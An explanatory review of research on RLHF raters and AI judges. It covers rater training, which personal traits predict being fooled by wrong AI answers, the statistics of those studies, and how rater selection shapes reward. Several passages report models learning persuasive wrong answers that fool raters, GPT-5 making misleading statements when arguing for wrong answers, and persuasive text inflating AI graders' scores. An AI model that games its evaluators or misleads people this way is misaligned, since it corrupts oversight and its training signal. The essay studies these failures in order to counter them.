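Employers faced a similar problem long before chatbots, because managers make systematic errors when they rate staff. One early remedy, rater error training, warned managers about common mistakes, such as giving everyone high marks. Frame-of-reference training instead teaches a shared standard. Trainees learn what good, average and poor performance look like on each aspect of a job, rate examples, and compare their ratings with experts' ratings.

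*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) reports that it had improved accuracy more than rater error training in earlier research. Frame-of-reference training helped people learn accurate standards, but warnings about errors gave them new biases. For example, a manager who has learned to avoid high marks may give everyone lower marks, much as some players of *Bad News* distrusted all headlines.

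*Rater training*, a study that separated the parts of the method, argues that earlier experiments lacked rigorous control groups, which may have inflated the reported benefit of training. Repeated practice at rating still improved accuracy compared with a stricter control group.

None of this research involved model answers. In a version for RLHF, raters might mark a series of proofs and then study an expert's marks and reasons, including for proofs that read well but contain a fatal gap. This training would probably help most where raters apply different standards, for example to answers that are correct but incomplete, though it can't give them knowledge they lack. Trainees could also learn the experts' mistakes and still score well, because researchers usually define accuracy as closeness to expert ratings.

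### Practice with known answers

Practice with feedback can improve discernment even when nobody explains a rule. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people saw pairs of texts and decided which one an AI had written. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. Since every pair contained one text of each kind, being more suspicious of every text could not have raised the score. Under the standard assumptions, the difference corresponds to an increase in truth sensitivity from about 0.2 to 0.55.

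Several people who received no feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they relied on a misleading sign. This pattern did not appear in the group that received feedback. However, the task was to identify the author of a text, and signs of AI authorship don't help evaluators choose between two answers that both come from a model.

Feedback has had smaller effects on judgements of news. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to inoculation games. In their experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination improved after *Bad News* only for those who also did the exercises, and by just 0.06 standard deviations, according to Seabrooke and colleagues. The prebunking meta-analysis found no significant effect of feedback. Headlines are false for many unrelated reasons,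 so learning about one may not help people much in judging the next. One model's mistakes may have more in common, which would make feedback more useful to raters, but these experiments don't test that.

In studies of model answers, feedback helped Jones and colleagues' participants distrust a bad advisor, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both feedback and pay. The meta-analysis supports a separate role for pay, since financial incentives helped people tell true news from false without changing their threshold for judging news true.

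### Changing the procedure

A company can also change how its raters work without changing the raters themselves. The classic example is cognitive forcing, which puts small obstacles in the user's way, such as a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer (*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Communications of the ACM). Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 with about 200 online workers. When a simulated AI made wrong suggestions, people with these obstacles did better than people who got explanations of the AI's advice. Another experiment from 2021 found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

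Changing how a system presents its advice has had mixed results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall, participants accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, which corresponds to a truth sensitivity of only about 0.3. More than two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right.

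Showing people the AI's confidence looks more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the system's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Visual explanations helped only slightly. The study compared the same people before and after the change, so practice could account for part of the gain.

A confidence display is useful only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that sounds certain of a wrong answer may also report high confidence, and the display would then reinforce the mistake. A company with a good independent signal of which answers are wrong could use that signal directly in training, and raters would add less. Cognitive forcing requires no information about which answers are wrong, but it relies on raters being able to find the error once they look.

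A procedure such as a timer has a practical advantage over training, because it reaches every rater at once and raters don't have to remember it or decide when to apply it. Training could be more useful when the work changes often, since a rater who has learned to check sources can do so on tasks that have no procedure.

### Who benefits most?

In Buçinca's experiment, cognitive forcing gave the most help to people who already had a high need for cognition. Making someone wait with a timer doesn't ensure that they use the time to check the answer. Similarly, the prebunking meta-analysis found that training improved discrimination among people with greater analytical thinking, who also became stricter. Both findings suggest that training and forcing could widen the differences between raters instead of helping those less inclined to think analytically catch up. Frame-of-reference training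 might narrow those differences. John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley, who proposed it in 1981, expected it to especially help raters with idiosyncratic standards.

Participants also disliked cognitive forcing. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the same article, thinks professionals may accept such obstacles when the stakes are high, while ordinary users would stop using the system. Raters can't easily stop using it, but many earn a fixed amount per example, so each delay would cost them money unless the company changed how it pays them.

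## How far can the trait findings be trusted?

Most experiments on AI advice show each person only a few wrong answers. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues each faced one question that the model got wrong. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with a chatbot faced three or four wrong answers on average and opened the chat for about half of them, so a typical person read about two. Two per person is enough to estimate how often people in general accept wrong answers, because luck averages out over hundreds of participants, but it is too few to judge reliably which people accept them more often.

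### Too few wrong answers per person

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between people instead of luck. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a score based on k answers, where r₁ is the reliability of a single answer:

reliability of k answers = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Unreliable scores make a real link look weaker. The attenuation formula gives the size of the reduction:

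observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and accepting wrong answers is 0.40, the trait test has a reliability of 0.70, and a person's judgment of a single answer has a reliability of 0.10. If each person judges four wrong answers, the reliability of the outcome is 4 × 0.10 / (1 + 3 × 0.10), or about 0.31. The observed correlation would then be 0.40 × √(0.70 × 0.31), or about 0.19.

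A study has 80% power if it would detect a real link four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires about 3 + (2.80 / z)² people, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) and r is the observed correlation.

| Wrong answers per person | Outcome reliability | Observed correlation | People needed | Total judgements of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 700 | 700 |
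| 4 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 225 | 900 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 85 | 3,400 |

The single-answer reliability of 0.10 is a guess, and the results depend on it. With four wrong answers per person, a study would need about 400 people if the reliability were 0.05 and about 140 if it were 0.20.

Cognitive reflection predicted judgements in Hubeny and colleagues' studies but not in Recchia's, and a difference in design could be enough to explain why. Under the original assumptions, a study like Recchia's, with one wrong answer for each of 192 people, would detect the link between cognitive reflection and judgements only about 31% of the time. Hubeny and colleagues showed each person 40 false statements, so the same true link would look almost three times as strong in their data.

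A study can show each person only a few wrong answers and still detect a link if it tests enough people. The last column of the table shows that spreading the judgements over more people reduces the total number needed. But many of these studies have both few wrong answers and few people. And a company that wants to know whether one particular rater is easily fooled can't make up for a short test by recruiting more people.

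Short trait tests add to the problem. If an eight-question test has a reliability of 0.70, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.54 for a four-question version and 0.37 for a two-question version. Recchia's version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) had four questions, the need-for-cognition scale used by Jones and colleagues had three, and Cheng and colleagues measured each Big Five trait with two.

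Low reliability hides real links, but small studies can also exaggerate the links they do find, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by 0.23. Their analysis of all three experiments, which used a slightly different comparison, found a weaker effect, with the odds multiplied by 0.37.

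### Many tests and few corrections

If a team tests ten unrelated traits that have no effect, it still has a 40% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05. Shaw and Nave's first experiment related four traits to three outcomes, which makes 12 tests, and they report no correction for the number of tests. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 12, giving a threshold of about 0.004. The links between trust or fluid intelligence and adopting wrong answers easily pass it. The link between need for cognitive closure and adopting the chatbot's answers (p = 0.036) does not, and neither does the link between need for cognition and consulting the chatbot less (p = 0.019). In Recchia's study, which used four reasoning tests, the result for numeracy would remain significant after such a correction, but the result for syllogisms would not.

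Jones and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but their result for need for cognition comes from pooling three experiments. Within single experiments, their questionnaire as a whole predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. They left the questionnaire out of their fourth experiment, so nobody has yet repeated the result on new people with the same method.

Hubeny and colleagues' findings are more reliable because they come from two studies. A trait with no real effect has about a 1 in 800 chance of reaching p < 0.05 in the same direction in both. Among 15 such traits, we would expect about 0.02 false positives, but four traits predicted truth sensitivity in both studies.

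### Knowing the answer already

A trait can seem to protect people from being fooled when they simply know the right answer. This is a serious problem for Shaw and Nave's result on fluid intelligence.

Jones and colleagues did more to separate the effect of traits from that of prior knowledge. Their questions had two options, and the trait analysis covered only cases where the advisor disagreed with the participant, so everyone who heard a wrong argument had started with the right answer. The analysis also adjusted for how confident people were in that answer. Some had probably guessed, but the link with need for cognition is less likely to be explained by what participants already knew.

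Some people also know the answers to the trait test. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, Haigh (2016) asked 142 online volunteers whether they had seen the original three CRT problems before. Over half had seen at least one, and they averaged 2.36 correct answers, compared with 1.48 for the others. People who had seen a particular problem nearly always solved it. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) found that 44% of a community sample of 2,272 people had seen the test or something similar, and that these people scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the rest. They were also younger and better educated, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

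Prior exposure to the test is even more common among paid research participants. *Upon Repeated Reflection* cites a 2015 study in which more than 75% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had already seen it. The paper also cites Bialek and Pennycook's analysis of six studies with about 2,500 people, in which those who had seen the test scored 1.65, compared with 1.02 for newcomers.

The CRT can still rank people correctly if exposure raises everyone's score by a similar amount, and Bialek and Pennycook concluded that it predicts other measures about as well among people who have seen it before. A more worrying possibility is that regular participants have practised both the CRT and judging headlines, which would create a link between the two that has little to do with reflection. Familiarity could matter more in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the main task was a reworded CRT, because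 someone who remembers the trick can reject a chatbot's wrong answer without being especially resistant to persuasion.

### Participants who secretly use AI

Some participants secretly get help from AI. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted text. The researchers suspected AI use if a participant copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open-ended answer, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute version of the survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including the few who were flagged.

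These figures may not apply to the trait studies. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not prove for certain who had used AI. They also looked for AI use only in written answers, whereas trait studies mostly use multiple-choice questions and ratings. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use in that group.

Even a little hidden AI use could distort a trait study. A participant who pastes both the CRT and the main task into another chatbot would score high on reflection and reject many wrong answers, while one who clicks at random would do badly on both. Either would strengthen the apparent link between reflection and good judgement. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users may have included both kinds of participant, since only 67% passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others.

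Shaw and Nave ran their first experiment in private laboratory cubicles, which makes hidden help less likely, and found clear effects of trust and fluid intelligence. Pennycook and Rand published their main results on headlines in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so their participants could not have used it. Hidden help is a greater concern for Jones and colleagues' findings. They removed 25 people across their four experiments who admitted using outside sources, but anyone who didn't admit it would have stayed in the data.

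### Students, crowdworkers and professional raters

In Jones's experiments, the need for cognition result comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, who took part for course credit and averaged about 21 years old. Shaw and Nave combined laboratory participants with people from Prolific. Professional raters, by contrast, follow written guidelines, often judge similar answers for weeks, and may lose the work if they do it badly.

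A company's raters may also have been screened. If the company selects for diligence and ability, its raters will differ less in those traits, and a trait predicts less when it varies less. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.28 with accepting wrong answers in the general population. If its spread among a company's raters is only 60% as large, the correlation among them falls to about 0.17.

The samples could also understate how much a trait matters. In Jones's second experiment, the AI persuaded 89% of students on the final question, which left little room for any trait to make a difference. Raters with more knowledge and time might be persuaded less often and differ more from one another.

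### When the answer key is wrong

To measure who is fooled, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and two evaluators each accept 90% of right answers. A careful evaluator who accepts 10% of truly wrong answers would appear to have a false positive rate of 14%, and a careless one who accepts 60% would appear to have a rate of 61.5%. Such errors in the answer key therefore raise the best evaluators' rates the most and make evaluators look more alike than they are. If the experts who wrote the key fell for a convincing mistake, anyone who spots it will be marked wrong for rejecting it.

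Even with a correct answer key, results can be misleading if the model doesn't argue for its assigned answer. Some of Recchia's participants seemed to have overcome a wrong model when it had actually supported the right answer. The AI advisors in Jones's experiments also conceded sometimes. On questions where the advisor's record gave no clue, people accepted significantly more right arguments than wrong ones. When the team excluded 12 of the 677 conversations because the advisor had conceded, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The estimate from the remaining conversations may be too low, because the advisor may have conceded to the people who were hardest to fool.

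Arguments for a right answer can also contain mistakes. One of Jones's questions was whether the Earth would be smoother than a real billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. When GPT-5 argued for the correct answer, it repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest at that scale as about 0.15 mm instead of 0.04 mm. A participant who noticed this mistake and rejected the argument would have been counted as wrong.

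### Would newer models change the results?

Recchia's first study used GPT-3.5, Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these, and some ways of catching a model out have probably become less useful.

Many of Recchia's participants succeeded by getting the model to contradict itself. Doing so may already have been harder with GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of its arguments for wrong answers, up from 66%. If need for cognition helps people mainly by making them question a model until it concedes, it will help less with models that don't concede. Jones and colleagues can't test this because the participants who talked to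 GPT-5 didn't complete the questionnaire.

Shaw and Nave's results depend less on which model was used, since hidden instructions determined its answers to the puzzles. A newer model with the same instructions would probably mislead people in much the same way. But newer models rarely make such simple mistakes on their own, so the results may apply to a kind of error that raters now seldom see. High trust in AI seems likely to remain a risk, because it makes people accept an answer without looking for the error.

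Almost everyone may miss the errors that remain. Suppose people accept half of a model's wrong answers on average. This could happen because each wrong answer fools a different half of the evaluators, or because half the answers fool everyone and the other half fool no one. In the second case, all evaluators have the same false positive rate, so no trait can predict who is fooled more often. They would also agree perfectly, and a company could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

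Real tasks fall in between. When Jones and colleagues tried out their 30 questions on 90 students, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% to 88% depending on the question. Even a strong trait has little effect on the errors that are hardest to spot. If 95% of people accept a wrong answer, a trait that halves the odds of accepting it still leaves acceptance at about 90%.

### Results for each trait

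The table covers the main studies of each trait. "Replicated" means that a second sample gave a similar result.

| Trait | Tested by | Direction found | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | Sultan, Pennycook and Rand, Hubeny; Recchia | Better at telling true news from false; no clear link with accuracy when using a model | Yes for news, no for model answers |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Hubeny | Better at telling true statements from false | Yes, but not tested on model answers |
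| Bullshit receptivity and conspiracy mentality | Hubeny | Worse at telling true statements from false | Yes, but not tested on model answers |
| Need for cognition | George; Shaw and Nave; Jones | Better at judging health posts; less often persuaded by AI or misled by its wrong answers | Partly; the AI results are clearest in pooled data |
| Fluid intelligence | Shaw and Nave | Adopted fewer wrong answers | Unclear; the second experiment combined right and wrong advice |
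| Numeracy | Recchia | Slightly more accurate | No; not significant in regressions |
| Trust in AI | Shaw and Nave; Mei | Consulted and followed AI more | Yes |
| Need for cognitive closure | Shaw and Nave | Adopted more of the chatbot's answers | Not retested |
| Buckpassing | Mei | Spent less time on AI explanations; no clear effect on accuracy | Not retested |
| Self-rated AI literacy | Fernandes | No clear link with score; slightly more overestimation | Yes |
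| Experience with AI | Cheng, Ibrahim | No clear effect on liking sycophantic answers | Yes, no effect in either team's tests |
| Professional experience | Dratsch and the aneurysm study; Recchia | Fewer errors after wrong advice on medical images; no clear effect for freelancers in law and medicine | Yes for medical images |
| Self-rated expertise | Jones | No overall link with resisting persuasion | Not retested |
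| Confidence in one's own answer | Jones, Rahman | Harder to persuade | Yes for resistance, mixed for discernment |
| Age | Sultan; the five-country COVID-19 study | Older people usually better at judging news or less susceptible to false claims | Mostly; the reverse in Mexico |
| Education | Sultan; the five-country COVID-19 study; the international study described by Dolan | Little or no benefit in two studies, lower susceptibility in the third | Mixed |
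| Big Five personality traits | Hubeny, Cheng | No reliable effect on judging statements or liking sycophantic answers | Yes, no reliable effect in either team's studies |
| Gender | Sultan, Cheng | No clear effect on judging news; no reliable effect on liking sycophantic answers | A possible difference in one sycophancy experiment did not appear in another |

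## Would choosing raters by trait change what a model is rewarded for?

A company that accepted the best-supported result on AI persuasion without question might hire raters who score high on need for cognition. Jones and colleagues found that an advisor persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in that trait. The size of the effect on a model's training would depend on how the company turns ratings into rewards.

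### Accepting or rejecting single answers

If a reward model learns to predict how often raters accept an answer, the average reward for a right answer is the raters' hit rate, and the average reward for a wrong answer is their false positive rate. The advantage of being right is the difference between these rates, so choosing stricter raters improves training only if it widens that difference.

In the earlier example, a lenient rater accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a stricter rater accepts 60% and 20%. Their truth sensitivity is almost the same, but right answers have a 30-point advantage in acceptance rate with the lenient rater and a 40-point advantage with the stricter one. Beyond some point, more strictness reduces this advantage. If the stricter rater accepted only 5% of wrong answers, with the same truth sensitivity, they would accept about 29% of right ones,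 and the advantage would shrink to 24 points. For a given truth sensitivity, the advantage is largest when the acceptance threshold is neutral (c = 0).

Two experiments on people who used a chatbot's answers show how much the direction can vary. In both, changing the conditions reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
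|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 87.6% to 92.2% | 80.0% to 57.7% | 7.6 to 34.5 points |
| AI-literacy text (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% to 63.2% | 55.9% to 48.7% | 25.0 to 14.5 points |

A company that looked only at wrong answers would count both as improvements, but the second would weaken the reward for being right.

When a model can't answer a question correctly, it can give either a plain wrong answer or a convincing one. In one of Wen's reading experiments, the more convincing style that the model learned raised raters' acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 percentage points. Choosing raters who accept both kinds of wrong answer 10 points less often would leave the incentive to be convincing unchanged, because the gap between the two would stay the same.

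### Choosing between two answers

For paired comparisons, the reward model learns from the share of raters who prefer each answer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the usual training loss for one comparison as −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Suppose a share q of raters prefers the wrong answer, and let Δ now be the wrong answer's score minus the right one's. The average loss is

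−q ln σ(Δ) − (1 − q) ln σ(−Δ)

and it is lowest when

Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The wrong answer therefore earns more whenever q is above 50%, however small the majority.

If need for cognition follows a bell curve, the top quarter of candidates average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. At 3.9 points per standard deviation, hiring only them would lower q by about 5 points.

| Share preferring the wrong answer, all raters | Reward difference | Share, top quarter only | Reward difference |
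|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | +0.08 | 47% | −0.12 |
| 60% | +0.41 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 80% | +1.39 | 75% | +1.10 |

Choosing raters by trait reverses which answer is rewarded only where raters were almost evenly split. To bring 60% down to 50%, the company would need raters who average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, or roughly the top 14 of every 1,000 candidates.

Halving the wrong answer's reward advantage can still matter, because developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer against the right one by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the penalty's strength. Suppose the model originally gave the wrong answer one time in ten, and β is 0.1. After training, it would give the wrong answer about 86% of the time with a reward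 difference of 0.41, and about 45% with 0.20. If β is 0.02, it would do so over 99% of the time with either difference. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation suggests that a modest improvement in raters helps more when the penalty is strong.

All of this assumes that resistance to persuasion carries over to ratings, which nobody has tested. Jones's participants talked with an advisor who disagreed with them, while a rater reads two finished answers. If people with a high need for cognition resist right and wrong arguments equally, q might not fall.

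### Pooling several raters

A company could instead ask several raters about each comparison and take the majority view. If each of five raters is wrong 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 32% of the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Majority voting therefore helps when an answer fools a minority of raters and hurts when it fools most of them. At the 60% error rate, training on majority votes would raise the wrong answer's advantage from 0.41 to 0.77.

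Selection and pooling work well together when raters are wrong about half the time. If selection lowers the error rate from 52% to 47%, a majority of five is wrong 44% of the time instead of 54%. But if selection lowers it only from 60% to 55%, the majority is still wrong 59% of the time, almost as often as a single rater was before selection.

Majority voting also gives a careless rater as much weight as a good one. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and scores raters by how often they match it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. When there are two options and errors are independent, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). A rater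 who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applied a version of this method to RLHF data and also gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. One of its two datasets had 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, whose estimated reliability averaged 0.65. On a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, one model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most other results improved too, though a few got slightly worse.

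These gains may not have come from finding the better raters. The method also discarded many more comparisons as ties (29% instead of 12%), which removes ambiguous cases regardless of who judged them. The second dataset did not identify its raters, so the team treated each rating position in the record as if it were a person, and the models still improved. But removing the comparisons that raters felt least confident about helped less, raising the win rate to 36.1%. The benchmarks measure which answers an AI judge prefers, so they can't show whether the models became more truthful.

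This kind of weighting fails when raters make the same errors. Suppose five raters judge 100 comparisons, and on 30 of them a convincing wrong answer fools the same four people. The fifth is right every time. The four always agree with the majority, so they get a reliability of 100%, while the best rater gets 70%. Repeating the calculation doesn't help. The method assumes that raters err independently, and four independent raters would hardly ever make the same 30 mistakes, so it scores the answers they share as correct.

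Other weighting methods have similar weaknesses. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater, but it can recover the true preferences only if most comparisons are reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistent their choices are over time and when the wording or order changes. This would catch people who choose at random, but a rater who is always persuaded by confident prose would get a very high score.

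### Testing raters on known answers

An answer key solves the problem of shared errors for the questions it covers. A company can give candidate raters a mix of right and convincingly wrong answers and hire those who tell them apart best. Would this hiring test work better than a trait test?

The earlier sample-size assumptions (a true correlation of 0.40, and reliabilities of 0.70 for the trait test and 0.10 for a single judgement) allow a rough comparison between a trait test and a test with known answers. A trait score would correlate with a rater's real tendency to accept wrong answers at 0.40 × √0.70, or 0.33. For a test with known answers, the correlation is the square root of the test's reliability. The last column shows how far below average the best-scoring quarter of candidates would be in their tendency to accept wrong answers.

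| Test | Correlation with real tendency | Gain from hiring the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Trait test | 0.33 | 0.43 standard deviations |
| 1 wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 4 wrong answers | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 20 wrong answers | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| 40 wrong answers | 0.90 | 1.15 |

On these assumptions, the trait test is worth about as much as one test question. If a single judgement has a reliability of only 0.05, the trait test is worth two or three questions. Candidates could also falsely claim on a questionnaire that they enjoy hard problems in order to get the job.

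Ordinary preference data would make a much less efficient test. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many ratings an expert would have to check to distinguish a careful rater from one who sometimes chooses at random. Three of the four datasets required 100 to 500 per rater, because reasonable people disagree about most of the comparisons. The fourth required far fewer because one answer was usually clearly better. The team points out that a company that could afford so much expert checking might as well have the experts do the rating. The calculation also covers only carelessness, so it doesn't show how many checks would identify careful raters who are still fooled.

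The main limitation of tests with known answers is that they can't include mistakes that fooled the experts who wrote them, and these could be the ones that matter most in training a strong model. In principle, choosing raters by a general trait could help with such mistakes, but no study has shown that it does. Candidates may also share the questions, and a good score in chemistry may be a poor guide to how well someone judges legal answers.

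*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal, 2025) tested whether a rationality test picks out better raters. Participants took a 20-item test and then judged GPT-4's answers to similar questions. High scorers disagreed with an expert 8% of the time, and low scorers 34%. When participants judged the same answers again, high scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts and low scorers 45%.

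These are large differences, but the experiment had just ten participants, and people who can solve such questions will naturally be better at marking them. The 45% is also odd, because someone tossing a coin would repeat about half of their verdicts, and people who agree with an expert two-thirds of the time should repeat more. The team did not train a model on either group's ratings, so the experiment can't show whether selecting raters changes what a model learns.

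### A model that adapts to its raters

Selected raters might reject many of today's wrong answers but still accept the ones a model learns to write for them. Suppose ordinary raters accept 60% of wrong answers with invented statistics and 55% of those with invented references, while selected raters accept 40% and 54%. At first, selection lowers the acceptance of invented statistics by 20 points. But invented references now earn the higher reward, so training favours them, and the selected raters end up accepting 54% of wrong answers, only 6 points below the ordinary raters' 60%.

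How much of the benefit lasts depends on why the selected raters do better. If they recognise one trick, the model can learn another. If they check claims against a source, the model has fewer ways to fool them. But training will favour errors that the source doesn't reveal, much as the wrong programs in Wen's study passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to run.

Wen's reading experiments also suggest that moderate screening isn't enough, since judges who had passed the team's screening still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. But this evidence is weak because the training is disputed and there was no unscreened group for comparison.

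Hiring only one type of person could make it easier for a model to adapt to its raters if they share blind spots. With a more varied group, a wrong answer has to convince several kinds of people to earn a high average reward. A company could also keep testing its raters on the newest model's mistakes, since a test based on last year's errors would miss any the model has learned to make since.

### How companies choose raters

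Published accounts mostly describe selecting raters for agreement, attention and subject knowledge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares several influential papers from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, without filtering by agreement. It hoped that a large, diverse dataset would make up for less checking.

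Agreement with researchers works as a known-answer test only if the researchers are right. When a wrong answer convinces the researchers, raters who are also convinced by it score higher on the test.

Later projects have used other checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests, asked raters to justify some of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, assigned work to 29 professional raters by subject expertise and past performance. Each made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look things up. Two raters judged each prompt independently and then discussed their disagreements. Discussion can correct a slip, but it may also spread a mistake from one rater to the other.

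Expert raters are expensive. Specialists earned $250 an hour judging answers in mathematics and 30 other subjects for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), though this was for a benchmark and not for training. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave the staff who trained its Grok chatbot tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It then dismissed many of the generalists, and People Matters reports that it planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

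Companies say less about how they choose raters for their newest models. ConductAtlas quotes a passage on crowd workers from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions but not how Anthropic or its suppliers choose the workers.

Coyne mainly argues that the right way to select raters depends on what the ratings are for. A company should choose the people most likely to be right when it needs evidence about facts, and a representative sample when raters stand in for the public on questions of value. Removing people with a low need for cognition would make that sample less representative. Coyne recommends splitting the work, so that one group might judge whether a medical answer is accurate and another whether its tone is acceptable.

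### When the judges are AI models

Choosing raters by trait would affect only part of a model's reward, since companies also use AI models as judges. Persuasive wording can mislead these judges too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade maths solutions that contained deliberate errors, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The added sentences raised the average score for wrong solutions by up to 8%. The most effective kind was a claim that the solution matched the judge's past assessments.

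The effect varied widely. GPT-4o, one of the stronger judges at the time, gave higher scores in 14 of 42 combinations of technique and test, and lower scores in the other 28. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped with some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse.

Newer judges may be less affected by flattery than by a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges saw a picture, a question and an answer, sometimes with an explanation.

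| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |

Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain ones. Adding an explanation clearly lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Much of the effect might therefore cancel out when a judge compares two answers that both have explanations. But when a judge scores one answer at a time, a model raises its score by explaining itself whether it is right or wrong, and the gain is slightly larger when it is wrong (12.7 points, against 10.7 when it is right).

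Two of the judges went against the trend. With a plain explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 68% of wrong answers, up from 61%, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 39%, up from 28%, though Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. Judges that were better at the task were not always harder to fool. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro (74% against 65%) but rejected only 33% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation.

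Across all 14 judges, that rejection rate ranged from 10% to 68%, so the choice of AI judge can matter far more than a 5-point improvement from selecting people by trait. Choosing a good AI judge is also easier, because a company can test one at little cost on thousands of answers already known to be right or wrong.

Pooling AI judges is less promising because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong. The middle verdict of three other models repeated the error in 82 and was right in one.
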